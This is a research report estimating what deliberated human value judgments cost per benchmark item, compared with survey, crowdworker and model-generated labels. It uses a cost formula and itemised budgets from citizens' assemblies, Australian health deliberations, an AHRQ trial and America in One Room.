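# What a deliberated value judgment costs per item, compared with survey, crowdworker and model-generated labels

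## What exactly is being priced?

A value benchmark is a set of questions or scenarios that researchers put to an AI model to see whether its answers match what people consider right, fair or acceptable. Unlike a mathematics test, a question such as whether a chatbot may play the part of a romantic partner has no answer key, so researchers usually ask people and compare the model's answers with theirs. They can ask a survey sample, paid online workers, or a group of ordinary citizens who first study the question and discuss it with one another. They can also ask another language model instead of people. Deliberation takes the most work, and nobody appears to have published a price per answer for it, so anyone who wants one has to work it out from the budgets of whole events.

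In this report, an *item* is one question or scenario in a benchmark, and a *judgment* is one person's or one model's answer to it. A *label* is the reference answer that the benchmark's makers record for an item, usually after combining several judgments. A *deliberated verdict* is a label that combines the judgments of people who received balanced information and discussed the item with others before answering.

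Benchmark makers sometimes write the labels themselves, and people can disagree with them often. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compares people's answers with the single "correct" labels in several common benchmarks. People agreed with the label 88% of the time on simple ethical questions and 72% on moral permissibility. On a test about social support, agreement was 45%, which is worse than guessing.

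Other teams avoid reference labels. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposing sides of public controversies, and uses a language model to score whether the tested model keeps to one view across each pair. Because this measures only consistency, a model could score well while disagreeing with nearly everyone. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge one another against a written description of a value system, without any labels, though the researchers still collected human judgments to validate the method.

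The case for paying people to deliberate is that their quick answers may not reflect views they actually hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) revives political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people will endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people agree that an AI model should "respect autonomy", for example, but their agreement may be what Converse called a non-attitude, an answer produced on the spot because somebody asked.

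### One item, four sources

Real participants have rated, for example, a proposal that informed users should be free to use AI chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. They answered on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

The deliberated answer comes from a forum on chatbot behaviour that Meta ran in October 2023 with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The forum was a deliberative poll. In the standard procedure, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the same questions again (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *What is Deliberative Polling®?*). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a newer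 deliberative poll from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes another, held that November with 503 people in India and the United States.

A survey answer to the same item exists too, because the 2023 organisers gave the questionnaire to a control group that did not deliberate.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) put the romance item and 64 other proposals to 4,088 American crowdworkers on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each worker rated the proposals in one of twelve topics, which works out to about 340 workers per topic, and then chatted with a language model. The rating before the chat is an ordinary crowdworker judgment. The study was designed to measure how chatbots move users' opinions, but its proposals and human ratings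 could also be used to study a chatbot's values.

To get a model-generated label, a researcher would give a model the proposal and a description of a person (age, party, education and so on), then ask for a number from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab (2026) did this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using questions from an earlier deliberative poll and asking them before and after a written briefing. None of the five models they tried changed its answers the way the human participants had. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

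### Judgment, label, event

Comparing the price of a judgment under one method with the price of an event under another can easily mislead. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), a worker earned 6 cents for marking the disease names in one medical abstract. Fifteen workers marked each abstract, so a label cost 90 cents. The whole job, 589 abstracts, cost $573.60, because 145 workers also received 30 cents each for a short survey and some training documents. Dividing the total by the number of abstracts gives 97 cents per label, which is the better figure because there would have been no labels without the training.

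*Judgment Sieve* (2023) reports paying some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another online labour platform, $0.30 or $0.50 per annotation, and others $20 for an hour-long discussion task. The hour covered ten discussions and ten annotations, so pay works out to $2 per discussed annotation, four to seven times the undiscussed rate. Comparing the full $20 with the pay for one undiscussed annotation would wrongly put the ratio at forty or more. These figures count only workers' pay.

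Survey firms measure cost per complete, meaning the cost of one respondent's finished questionnaire. Dividing that by the number of questions gives the cost per judgment.

### The cost of one deliberated item

A short sum covers the main expenses:

Cost per item = F/K + b + N·r/q + N·t·w + (N/g)·t·m

Statisticians have long costed surveys this way. *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, by Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, divides the cost of a 2002 household survey in Laos into a fixed sum, $95 for each urban village in the sample, $149 for each rural village, and $24 for each household interviewed. In this report, discussion groups correspond to villages and participants to households.

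F is the fixed cost, which organisers pay regardless of how many items people judge, and K is the number of items that share it. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong count planning, design, preparation, management, data processing, analysis and the presentation of results as fixed costs, though they acknowledge that some processing costs grow with the sample.

The briefing cost, b, pays for researching, writing and checking balanced material on one item.

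If N people judge each item, and each person costs r to recruit and judges q items, the recruitment cost per item is r/q for each person. Travel and hotel bills for a face-to-face event belong in r, because organisers pay them per head. One-time preparation is spread across items in the same way. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had some crowdworkers talk through their own life experience with a chatbot before labelling possible hate speech. These workers spent a median of 18.6 minutes on everything other than labelling, compared with 7.9 minutes for workers who did not have the conversation. The difference works out to about one extra minute per item if each worker labels ten items, or about six seconds if each labels a hundred.

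The term N·t·w is the total honoraria for N people who each spend t hours on the item at w per hour. Paid reading time counts toward t.

The last cost is moderation. N people in groups of g make N/g groups, and each group needs a moderator for t hours at m per hour. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the usual online room as 8 to 15 participants discussing a single agenda for an hour.

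A hypothetical benchmark has 100 items, fixed costs of US$20,000 and briefing costs of $200 per item. Forty-eight people judge each item. Each person costs $50 to recruit, judges eight items, spends half an hour on each item and earns $25 an hour. They work in groups of twelve, each with a moderator who earns $75 an hour. These round numbers show how the total depends on its parts, and none comes from a real event's budget.

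| Term | Hypothetical deliberation, per item | Survey | Crowdwork | Model-generated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/K, fixed cost | $20,000 / 100 = $200 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| b, briefing | $200 | Vanishes | Vanishes, apart from short instructions | Vanishes, unless the prompt includes a briefing |
| N·r/q, recruitment | 48 × $50 / 8 = $300 | Stays | Small; mostly training or screening | Vanishes |
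| N·t·w, honoraria | 48 × 0.5 × $25 = $600 | Stays, with a much smaller t | Stays, with a much smaller t | Vanishes; a charge per model call replaces it |
| (N/g)·t·m, moderation | 4 × 0.5 × $75 = $150 | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Total | $1,450 | | | |

In total, the project needs 600 participants for four hours each and yields 4,800 judgments for $145,000. One could truthfully report its cost as $30 per judgment, $1,450 per label or $145,000 per event.

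### One decision or forty-eight answers

The $30 figure holds only if participants answer individually, as they do in a deliberative poll, where the label is the distribution of their answers. At the 2011 South Korean event, for example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% of participants before deliberation to 78% after.

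In other formats, the whole group works towards one answer. Citizens' juries commonly end in a joint recommendation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* presents results from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes opinion statements on a group's behalf.

If the hypothetical item went through such a process at the same cost, and each group of twelve had to settle on an answer, $1,450 would buy four group decisions at about $360 each. If all 48 people had to agree on one text, it would buy a single decision. Neither version would have a price per judgment, because nobody would have recorded individual judgments. The actual cost would probably be higher, since drafting and voting add time that a private questionnaire doesn't require. For a benchmark, individual answers are usually better value, because researchers can average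 them, see how divided people were, and estimate the error in the label.

### What shrinks as the benchmark grows

Only F/K, the fixed cost divided by the number of items, falls as items are added. The hypothetical verdict costs $3,250 with 10 items, $1,450 with 100, and $1,270 with 1,000. It never falls below $1,250, the marginal cost of adding an item. At that rate, human verdicts for a set as large as VAL-Bench would cost about $144 million.

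The marginal cost of an item is $950 if the participants already recruited have a free half hour, because no new recruits are needed. The time spent on each item affects the cost more. Hewitt and colleagues' 65 proposals fall into twelve topics, so deliberators discussed them in batches of about five. If a batch of five gets an hour, each proposal gets twelve minutes. With t = 0.2 and the same four hours per person, each participant judges twenty items, and the total cost per item drops from $1,450 to $820. It is debatable whether a twelve-minute share of a wider conversation counts as deliberation, and the $630 saving per item depends on accepting that it does.

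Larger groups save money because they need fewer moderators, but people who have talked together tend to answer alike, so they give researchers less information than the same number of strangers would. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong give the standard correction for samples clustered in villages. Variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(g − 1), the design effect, where g is the cluster size and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are. If ρ were 0.05 in discussion groups of twelve, the factor would be 1.55, and 48 participants would provide as much information as about 31 independent ones. They also give the most economical cluster size, which is the square root of (cost of adding a cluster ÷ cost of adding a member) × (1 − ρ)/ρ. In the hypothetical case, a further group costs $37.50 an item and a further participant $18.75. The best group size then works out at about six if ρ is 0.05 and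 about fourteen if it is 0.01, so twelve is a sensible choice only if people's answers stay fairly independent after discussion.

Real budgets are hard to sort into these terms. *Survey Costs* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a European survey of ageing whose contractors had to mark each of 11 budget components as fixed or variable. They all agreed on how to classify only one. Deliberation budgets will be just as hard to classify, since a moderator looks like a fixed cost if they are on the permanent staff but not if they are hired by the hour. *Survey Costs* also separates out infrastructure, such as software that an organisation uses across many studies. An organiser who already owns a discussion platform may leave it out of the budget, and a newcomer who copies that budget will then have too little money.

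### What the cheaper methods leave out

Surveys and crowdwork have no briefing or moderator, which removes $350 of the hypothetical $1,450. They save more by reducing t, because reading a proposal and choosing a number takes far less than half an hour. Both still have recruitment costs, though on a crowdwork platform much of that cost is for training, like the 30 cents per worker in the medical job.

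For a model-generated label, a charge for each call to the model replaces every term that contains N. The fixed cost remains, because somebody has to write and test the prompts, and anyone who wants to know whether the labels resemble human answers must buy some human answers, as Chang and colleagues did.

Researchers can also pay for simulated discussion among several copies of a model. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests this against a real deliberative poll in South Korea in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents, built from real respondents' survey records, exchanged arguments and often revised their positions. But in five of the six models, agents that never saw one another's turns ended with nearly the same average balance of opinion, so the extra model calls for the exchange made very little difference on that measure.

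## What does a deliberative event cost, line by line?

The hypothetical benchmark used round numbers. Real cost figures come mostly from mini-publics, groups of ordinary people chosen to reflect a population and brought together to deliberate. They usually advise governments on matters such as housing or health care. The organisers of the events below were not labelling benchmark items, but they had to buy most of what a benchmark maker would.

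Because events vary so much in size and length, the fairest comparison is the cost per *participant-hour*, or one participant deliberating for one hour. The hypothetical benchmark costs $145,000 for 2,400 participant-hours, or about US$60 per participant-hour, and most real events cost more per participant-hour.

### An itemised budget for 50 people

The two most common kinds of mini-public, the citizens' assembly and the citizens' jury, are basically the same process at different sizes. Citizens in Power's *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator*, a blank budgeting spreadsheet, sets the dividing line between them at 40 participants.

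Involve, a British charity that runs events of both kinds, gives an indicative budget for a local assembly in its *Frequently asked questions*. The budget assumes about 50 people who spend 32 hours learning about an issue, discussing it and agreeing on recommendations. The totals and the last column below are calculated from Involve's figures.

| Line | Cost | Per participant-hour |
|---|---|---|
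| Participants: invitations, selection, gifts, travel | £20,000–£30,000 | £12.50–£18.75 |
| Experts' and advisers' expenses | £500–£1,500 | £0.31–£0.94 |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | £4.69–£9.38 |
| Preparation and design, including materials | £15,000–£25,000 | £9.38–£15.63 |
| Meetings: facilitators and support staff | £20,000–£30,000 | £12.50–£18.75 |
| Reporting and contact with participants | £3,000–£6,000 | £1.88–£3.75 |
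| Total | £66,000–£107,500 | £41–£67 |

The gift in the first line is an honorarium of about £75 a day. If the 32 hours fill four days, honoraria come to £15,000, or 14% to 23% of the total. That leaves £5,000 to £15,000 in that line for finding the participants and paying their fares.

Organisers pay for gifts, rooms and meeting staff by the day, but for the lottery, design and report only once. A longer assembly would cost roughly £27 to £38 per extra participant-hour, well below the average of £41 to £67. A benchmark maker who has already gathered a group should therefore keep it working for as long as people stay attentive.

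Involve's current price ranges are much higher. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people, and *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* gives £60,000 to £200,000 for around 12 to 30 people who meet for two to seven days. At the bottom of the assembly range, 50 people meeting for 32 hours would cost £94 per participant-hour, at least 40% more than the itemised budget allows.

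Much of the gap comes from differences in what the figures cover. The itemised budget is for a local event and includes only direct costs. It covers travel and lunches for members, but no hotel rooms for them and no publicity. The current range also includes national assemblies, and Involve lists communication, follow-up, and the level of "creativity and support" among the factors that affect the price. General inflation has probably added to the gap too. Involve doesn't break down the current range, so how much each factor matters is a guess.

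Juries cost less than assemblies in total but more per person. A jury of 12 for £60,000 costs £5,000 per person, and a jury of 30 for £200,000 costs about £6,700. An assembly costs £3,000 per person if the smallest budget goes with the smallest group and the largest with the largest. Even a 12-person jury needs someone to design the process and prepare the evidence, and the cost of that work is spread over fewer people.

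### Accounts of real events

Two Australian health deliberations provide the most detailed figures for what organisers actually spent, rather than the forecasts in indicative budgets. *The ASTUTE Health study protocol* (Watt, Hiller and colleagues, 2012) describes these deliberations, which asked what the government should pay for in fertility treatment and in blood tests for vitamin B12 and folate. Doctors, former patients and ordinary citizens met separately, the first two groups for about four hours and the citizens over two days. The fertility deliberation cost A$90,504 and involved 31 people, while the blood-test deliberation cost A$93,041 and involved 40. Both sums cover spending between 2009 and 2012.

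Ireland has published accounts for a much bigger event, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which included 99 members of the public. *Procurement and Costs* lists €653,037.80 of spending between July 2019 and June 2022. The assembly moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the accounts combine the costs of in-person and online meetings.

Other organisers give only a total. *Ready, Set, Show*, a set of slides in which organisers present their own assemblies, includes one from Gibsons, a town of about 5,000 people in British Columbia. In 2024, 25 residents each spent 30 hours working on recommendations about housing and the town's long-term plan. The assembly cost CAD 84,000, including honoraria, childcare, transport, meals and staff overtime, or CAD 112 per participant-hour.

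### Recruitment

Assembly organisers usually recruit by lottery. They invite many people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. Few people reply. According to *Ready, Set, Show*, organisers in Burnaby, Canada, sent 26,000 letters for a 40-seat assembly, or 650 per seat, and received 579 replies. Copenhagen invited 50,000 residents through the municipality's digital post to fill 36 places. Gibsons did better by writing to every household, which brought 274 applications for 25 places.

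Watt and colleagues hired a recruitment company to find citizens, contacted doctors through professional bodies and letters, and advertised in a newspaper for former patients. Recruitment cost A$7,153, which was about A$100 per participant and 4% of the total cost. It may therefore be fairly cheap for researchers who can accept a smaller and rougher sample than a public assembly needs.

### Honoraria

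Payments to participants made up 10% of the cost of the two Australian deliberations, or A$19,080, compared with 41% of the cost per item in the hypothetical benchmark. Watt and colleagues describe the Australian payments as small sums to cover expenses, but they averaged about A$270 per person.

The Irish accounts have no separate line for honoraria. They list €92,955 for travel and other member-related expenses, about €940 per member. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that Boulder, Colorado, pays each assembly member $1,000, and that these stipends, along with childcare, translation and transport, are among the assembly's largest costs.

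Doubling the honoraria in Australia would have raised the total by only a tenth. An organiser who cuts participants' pay won't save much, and may lose the people who can't afford to give up a weekend.

### Briefing materials and experts

Involve budgets £15,000 to £25,000 for preparation and design, which covers background research, writing materials and planning the sessions. It budgets only £500 to £1,500 for experts, because this covers their expenses but not their time.

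The Australian researchers spent A$16,192 on expert witnesses, 9% of the total. The experts spoke about health funding, the safety and effectiveness of the treatment or test, economics and, for fertility treatment, ethics. The evidence came from systematic reviews that the project had commissioned beforehand, and Watt and colleagues leave out the cost of those reviews. Ireland spent €43,604 on research, 7% of its total.

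Each of these events covered one broad subject. The hypothetical benchmark's budget included $200 per item to brief participants, or $20,000 for all 100 items, which is roughly Involve's preparation budget for a single assembly. A benchmark whose items all concern one subject, such as chatbot behaviour, could use one set of materials and stay near that sum. A benchmark that covers euthanasia, water rights and school uniforms would need separate materials for each subject, which would cost more.

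### Moderation and venue

Involve's figure for running the meetings works out to £12.50 to £18.75 per participant-hour. The hypothetical benchmark was only $6.25, based on one moderator at $75 an hour for twelve people. Involve's figure is higher mostly because it covers more staff, including a lead facilitator, small-group facilitators and support staff, as well as everyone's travel and accommodation.

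Facilitation and its associated costs came to A$18,807 in Australia, 10% of the total. The researchers also paid a stenographer A$14,427, more than the facilitators' own fees, because they needed a full transcript to study how people argued. A benchmark that uses only the private questionnaire at the end could omit the transcript.

The Irish accounts combine recruitment, facilitation and note-taking in a single line of €229,021, or 35% of the total, so they don't show what facilitation alone cost.

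Rooms and food cost Involve £150 to £300 per participant and cost the Australian researchers about A$250 per participant. The Australians spent another A$8,202 on flights and accommodation. Ireland's assembly met partly online, but Ireland still paid €87,277 for conference facilities, catering and accommodation, and €50,564 for technical services.

### Staff time

Staff is the largest item in the Australian accounts. The two deliberations cost A$183,544 in total, including A$70,000 for administrative salaries and A$9,600 for project management. Those two items make up 43% of the total and are four times the honoraria, without counting the lead investigators' time.

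Other organisers hide this cost, usually unintentionally. Ireland paid its assembly's salaries and office costs from other funds and left them out of the published figures. Gibsons counted staff overtime, which suggests that the town's ordinary payroll covered the rest of its employees' work. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city budgeted $150,000, but New America puts the assembly's full value closer to half a million dollars after adding private money, nonprofit help and volunteered staff time.

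### The AHRQ trial

The most detailed American budget comes from an experiment for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency that wanted to know which methods of deliberation work and how much money and time they take. Its contractor, the American Institutes for Research, randomly assigned people to one of four methods or to a control group that only read the briefing materials. AHRQ's *Supporting Statement A* (2012) gives the plan and budget. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial as carried out between August and November 2012 in Chicago, Sacramento, Silver Spring and Durham.

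Participants discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. A value benchmark might include this sort of question, so the trial is a better guide to cost than an assembly about a town plan. The table's figures for hours, attendance and experts come from Carman and colleagues, and the payment figures come from AHRQ's plan.

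| Method | Format | Hours | People who attended | Payment | Payment per hour of sessions | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | One meeting in person | 2 | 309 | $100 | $50 | None |
| Online Deliberative Polling | Four weekly online sessions | 5 | 262 | $125 | $25 | Three, who recorded answers |
| Community Deliberation | Two meetings in person, with online discussion between them | 6 | 292 | $160 | $27 | Two, on a discussion board |
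| Citizens' Panel | One three-day meeting in person | 20 | 98 | $325 | $16 | Seven, mostly answering questions in person |

The Citizens' Panel was shorter than the 24 hours that AHRQ had planned. The other three methods kept their planned length.

The short method's rate of $50 an hour counts only time in the session. Participants also had up to an hour of reading and about 65 minutes of surveys, and those who met in person had to travel. With the reading and surveys included, Brief Citizens' Deliberation paid about $24 an hour and the Citizens' Panel about $15. AHRQ valued people's time at $21.74 an hour, the average American wage in 2011, and only the shortest method paid more. An ethics board reviewed the payments to make sure they were not large enough to pressure people into taking part.

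AHRQ planned to pay 960 deliberators a total of $142,080 and 336 control group members $75 each, or $25,200 in total. Payments to deliberators make up 3.1% of the $4,616,512 budget, or 3.6% with the control group included. (The printed lines add up to $7,296 less than AHRQ's stated total, too little to affect these shares.) Deliberators' payments are about 9% of the $1,636,473 set aside for running the methods.

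#### Recruits who did not come

Recruiters signed up 1,358 people to deliberate, and 961 (71%) came. Attendance was 75% for the single two-hour meeting, 74% for the three-day panel, and 68% for the two methods that spread their sessions over several days or weeks. Of the people who only had to read at home, 91% took part. At the average attendance rate, an organiser would have to recruit about 141 people to fill 100 seats.

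A budget should therefore use the recruitment cost per person who attends. At 71% attendance, the hypothetical benchmark's $50 per recruit would rise to about $71 per attendee. Longer sessions don't seem to reduce attendance much among people who have agreed to come, since turnout for the three-day panel was almost as high as for the two-hour meeting. Spreading sessions over several separate dates may reduce it more, but participants chose which methods they were willing to join, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each one.

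#### What belongs to deliberation and what to the trial

A benchmark maker would not need to repeat AHRQ's experiment. Five of the experiment's line items, totaling $1,085,093, served mainly to compare the methods and publish the results: the evaluation plan ($214,566), the conceptual framework ($50,195), the technical expert panel ($117,793), data processing and analysis ($566,846) and reporting ($135,693).

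The remaining direct costs are closer to what deliberation itself required:

- $1,636,473 for running the methods
- $368,624 for educational materials
- $177,580 for technology
- $60,106 for project management

These costs total $2,242,783, about two-thirds of direct spending. The plan called for 6,048 participant-hours of deliberation, so they come to $371 per participant-hour before overhead.

AHRQ budgeted $1,281,340 for overhead, about 39 cents for every dollar of direct cost. If overhead is allocated in proportion to direct cost, the deliberation cost about $3.1 million, or $514 per participant-hour. Dividing the entire budget by the same hours would give $763, but that would include the costs of the rest of the experiment.

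This division is rough. The cost of running the methods includes some work for the trial, such as managing the control group and the random assignment, so deliberation itself probably cost less. But the trial's costs include all the data processing, some of which a benchmark maker would also need.

Educational materials were expensive. The team wrote five case studies, on topics ranging from antibiotic overuse to the choice between a distant hospital with more experience and a local one with less. The materials budget works out to nearly $74,000 per case study, though it also paid for general reading on medical research and health costs. Each case study supported hours of discussion, and hundreds of people used the same materials. At that rate, the materials alone for a benchmark with 100 topics would cost $7.4 million.

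The $371 is an average across four very different methods. Recruiting somebody and sending them materials costs about the same whether they deliberate for two hours or twenty, so the two-hour method probably cost much more per hour than the panel. Carman and colleagues refer readers to a 2014 final report to AHRQ for the resources each method required and do not repeat the figures, so all the dollar amounts here are planned spending. If AHRQ spent exactly what it planned, each of the 5,640 participant-hours people actually attended cost $398 before overhead.

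The trial also helps with choosing a group size. Carman and colleagues found that answers within a group were barely more alike than answers from different groups, with within-group correlations (ρ) mostly below 0.02. At ρ = 0.02, the design effect for a group of twelve is 1.22, and the most economical group in the hypothetical benchmark would have about ten people, close to AHRQ's twelve.

### Cost per participant and per participant-hour

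The last two columns below are arithmetic, and the table keeps each event's own currency and prices.

| Event | People | Hours each | Total | Per participant | Per participant-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK local assembly, indicative | 50 | 32 | £66,000–£107,500 | £1,320–£2,150 | £41–£67 | Involve |
| UK assembly, bottom of current range | 50 | 32 (assumed) | £150,000 | £3,000 | £94 | Involve |
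| UK jury, bottom of current range | 12 | 16 (assumed) | £60,000 | £5,000 | £313 | Involve |
| UK jury, top of current range | 30 | 56 (assumed) | £200,000 | £6,667 | £119 | Involve |
| Australia, fertility treatment, 2009–12 | 31 | About 6.6 | A$90,504 | A$2,919 | About A$440 | Watt and colleagues |
| Australia, blood tests, 2009–12 | 40 | About 6.2 | A$93,041 | A$2,326 | About A$370 | Watt and colleagues |
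| Ireland, gender equality, 2019–22 | 99 | Not given | €653,038 | €6,596 | Unknown | Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality |
| Gibsons, Canada, 2024 | 25 | 30 | CAD 84,000 | CAD 3,360 | CAD 112 | *Ready, Set, Show* |
| Burnaby, Canada, 2024 | 40 | 52 | About CAD 550,000 | CAD 13,750 | CAD 264 | *Ready, Set, Show* |
| Norway, use of the oil fund | 66 | 55 | US$365,000 | US$5,530 | US$101 | *Ready, Set, Show* |
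| AHRQ trial, deliberation only, before overhead, planned 2012 | 960 | 6.3 on average | US$2,242,783 | US$2,336 | US$371 | AHRQ |
| AHRQ trial, deliberation only, with overhead, planned 2012 | 960 | 6.3 on average | About US$3.1 million | US$3,236 | US$514 | AHRQ |

The hours in the jury rows are based on an assumed eight-hour day. The Australian hours are based on the assumptions that doctors and patients spent four hours in each session, that every general practitioner attended both of their sessions, and that citizens spent only the time on the printed agenda, about seven hours over the two days. Counting the citizens' breaks and introductions would lower the cost per hour.

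Longer events tend to cost less per hour. The Australian deliberations and the AHRQ trial averaged between six and seven hours per person and are the most expensive by the hour, while Gibsons and Norway, at 30 and 55 hours, are among the cheapest. The order changes when cost is measured per participant, and the AHRQ trial before overhead costs less than half as much as the Norwegian assembly. Length isn't the only difference between the events, because the ones with high hourly costs were research projects with more administration and better bookkeeping than the ordinary assemblies.

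The same university centre presented both Canadian assemblies, but Burnaby's cost about US$194 per participant-hour and Gibsons' about US$82, at the exchange rate implied by New America's figures for another Canadian assembly. Burnaby's met for longer, so length doesn't explain its higher hourly cost. Its organisers had community volunteers hold parallel discussions in several languages, and one of their own lessons was to "scale back production value". Gibsons had a smaller population to reach and may have had more unpaid help.

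The hypothetical benchmark's $60 is optimistic compared with these figures. It is close to Involve's indicative budget, which is for a lean local event with experts who speak for free. A team that has to hire staff and commission evidence should expect to pay more. For most of the formats here, $100 to $400 per participant-hour is a reasonable planning range.

### What budgets leave out

The Citizens in Power cost calculator is useful mainly as a list of costs that organisers forget. It includes the organisation's own staff and cover for their normal work, fundraising, evaluation, an independent oversight group, an advisory panel to select evidence, training for facilitators, technical support for participants, and a contingency fund. Involve's indicative budget has no separate line for most of these.

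Volunteer experts are another hidden subsidy. An academic may speak to a citizens' assembly for free because it could change the law. She might not do the same for the makers of a benchmark, particularly if they worked for an AI company, so they should probably budget for her fee.

Public assemblies also have costs that a benchmark maker could almost entirely avoid. Citizens in Power lists a press team, live streaming, a celebratory event, a documentary, and a group of citizens to monitor what happens to the recommendations. Ireland spent €77,199, or 12% of the published total, on its website, advertising, broadcasting, media services and photography.

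The savings are smaller than the costs left out of the published figure, though. If administrative salaries made up 38% of the full cost in Ireland, as they did in Australia, they would add about €400,000 to the published figure. That amount is an illustration, not an estimate of what Ireland paid, but it is five times what a benchmark maker would save by dropping the publicity.

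## How many verdicts does one event yield, and what does each cost?

In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought 523 American voters to a resort near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss the main issues of the coming presidential election. Its approximate cost and the number of questions in the poll are public, so we can estimate the cost per verdict.

The cost comes from The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America*, which reports that Helena, the nonprofit organisation behind the event, raised about $3 million for it. (The newspaper counts 526 voters because three of the people who came did not complete the final survey.)

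*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports 47 policy proposals. Helena's *America in One Room* lists ten each on health care, the economy and foreign policy, nine on immigration, and eight on the environment, which also adds up to 47. Stanford News (2021) mentions "some 49", which would lower the cost per proposal by only 4%.

Participants rated every proposal privately on a scale from 0 to 10, so the event produced 47 sets of answers that a benchmark could use as labels. The prices below are calculated and given in 2019 US dollars.

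| $3 million divided by | Number | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 523 | $5,736 |
| Issues | 5 | $600,000 |
| Proposals | 47 | $63,830 |
| Individual ratings of proposals | 24,581 | $122 |

The $3 million is a rough figure because it is what Helena raised, and the newspaper doesn't break down the spending. Voters received airfare, hotel rooms, meals and an honorarium. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited them along with a control group of 844 people. Helena also worked on publicity and held weekly planning calls for more than a year. Some of this work may have had other funding. If that funding added a fifth to the cost, each proposal would come to about $77,000.

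Each participant spent about 15 hours in sessions on the five issues, so the cost was $382 per participant-hour. That is near the top of the $100 to $400 planning range from the previous section.

### Nine minutes per proposal

The figure of $64,000 per proposal understates the cost of deliberation, because the agenda allotted time by issue rather than by proposal. Each issue had 90 minutes of small-group discussion and 90 minutes with experts. If a group divided its 90 minutes of discussion on health care evenly among the ten proposals, each got nine minutes. In a group of 13, that is about 40 seconds of speech per person. The actual time was shorter, since the groups also watched an introductory video and had to agree on questions for the experts.

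The groups probably didn't divide their time evenly, either. The New York Times describes one group sharing personal stories about the Affordable Care Act and another still talking about immigration long after the session should have ended. Some groups may never have reached some proposals, though only transcripts could show how many.

One could still argue for counting the proposals, because the briefing booklet gave arguments for and against each one, and discussing one immigration proposal surely helps people think about the next. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, the organisers' summary of the results, says participants deliberated "in depth" on specific proposals.

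But the organisers' own research makes this hard to accept for a proposal that nobody discussed. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier deliberative polls separated reading from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that reading about a proposal without discussing it leaves out the most important part of the process.

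### A strict count and a loose count

The number of verdicts an event yields depends on what counts as a verdict. A *loose count* includes every question participants answered on the final questionnaire. A *strict count* includes only the items with their own discussion time on the agenda.

For America in One Room, the loose count is at least 47 verdicts. Also counting the questionnaire's general questions, such as whether taxes should be kept low, would lower the cost per verdict. The strict count is five, at $600,000 each. Even five is generous, because "immigration" is not a question that could be used in a benchmark, and a purist could say the event produced no strict verdicts.

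The loose count is easy to inflate. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* describes one-day workshops in South Korea with 30 lay participants, about two hours of information and about two hours of debate. Most of the survey questions asked how far people agreed with a decision. An organiser could add ten more such questions at almost no cost, which would lower the price per verdict without any more discussion.

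The same two counts can be applied to two of the budgets from the previous section.

For the AHRQ trial's three-day Citizens' Panel, the *Citizens' Panel Facilitator's Guide* plans for 24 participants, 24 hours and five topics discussed separately: antibiotics for children's colds, stents for heart disease, statins, obesity, and the choice between hospitals that perform an operation often or rarely. At the trial's average of $371 per participant-hour before overhead, one panel would cost about $214,000, or $43,000 per topic. With overhead, each topic would cost about $59,000. These estimates are probably high, because the panel probably cost less per hour than the trial's average.

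A loose count is harder to make for the panel, since AHRQ's final survey covered medical evidence in general rather than the individual cases. The nearest equivalent is to count the ten questions printed in the case studies, which lowers the price to about $21,000 per question. Two of these would make poor benchmark items because they are only about whether new information about cost has changed the reader's mind.

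Involve's indicative budget for a local assembly is £66,000 to £107,500 for 50 people and 32 hours. It doesn't include an agenda, so the number of items the assembly could cover has to be estimated from the pace of other events. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* describes an event where participants spent three weekends considering whether public insurance should pay for eight kinds of care, such as dental braces for young people and total body scans. Each case typically took two to three hours. If Involve's assembly spent 24 of its 32 hours on items, it could cover eight at three hours each, or 75 at the pace of America in One Room, which was about 19 minutes per proposal including the expert sessions.

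| Event | Count | Verdicts | People per verdict | Cost per verdict | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | Loose | 47 | 523 | $63,830 | $122 |
| America in One Room, 2019 | Strict | 5 | 523 | $600,000 | $1,147 |
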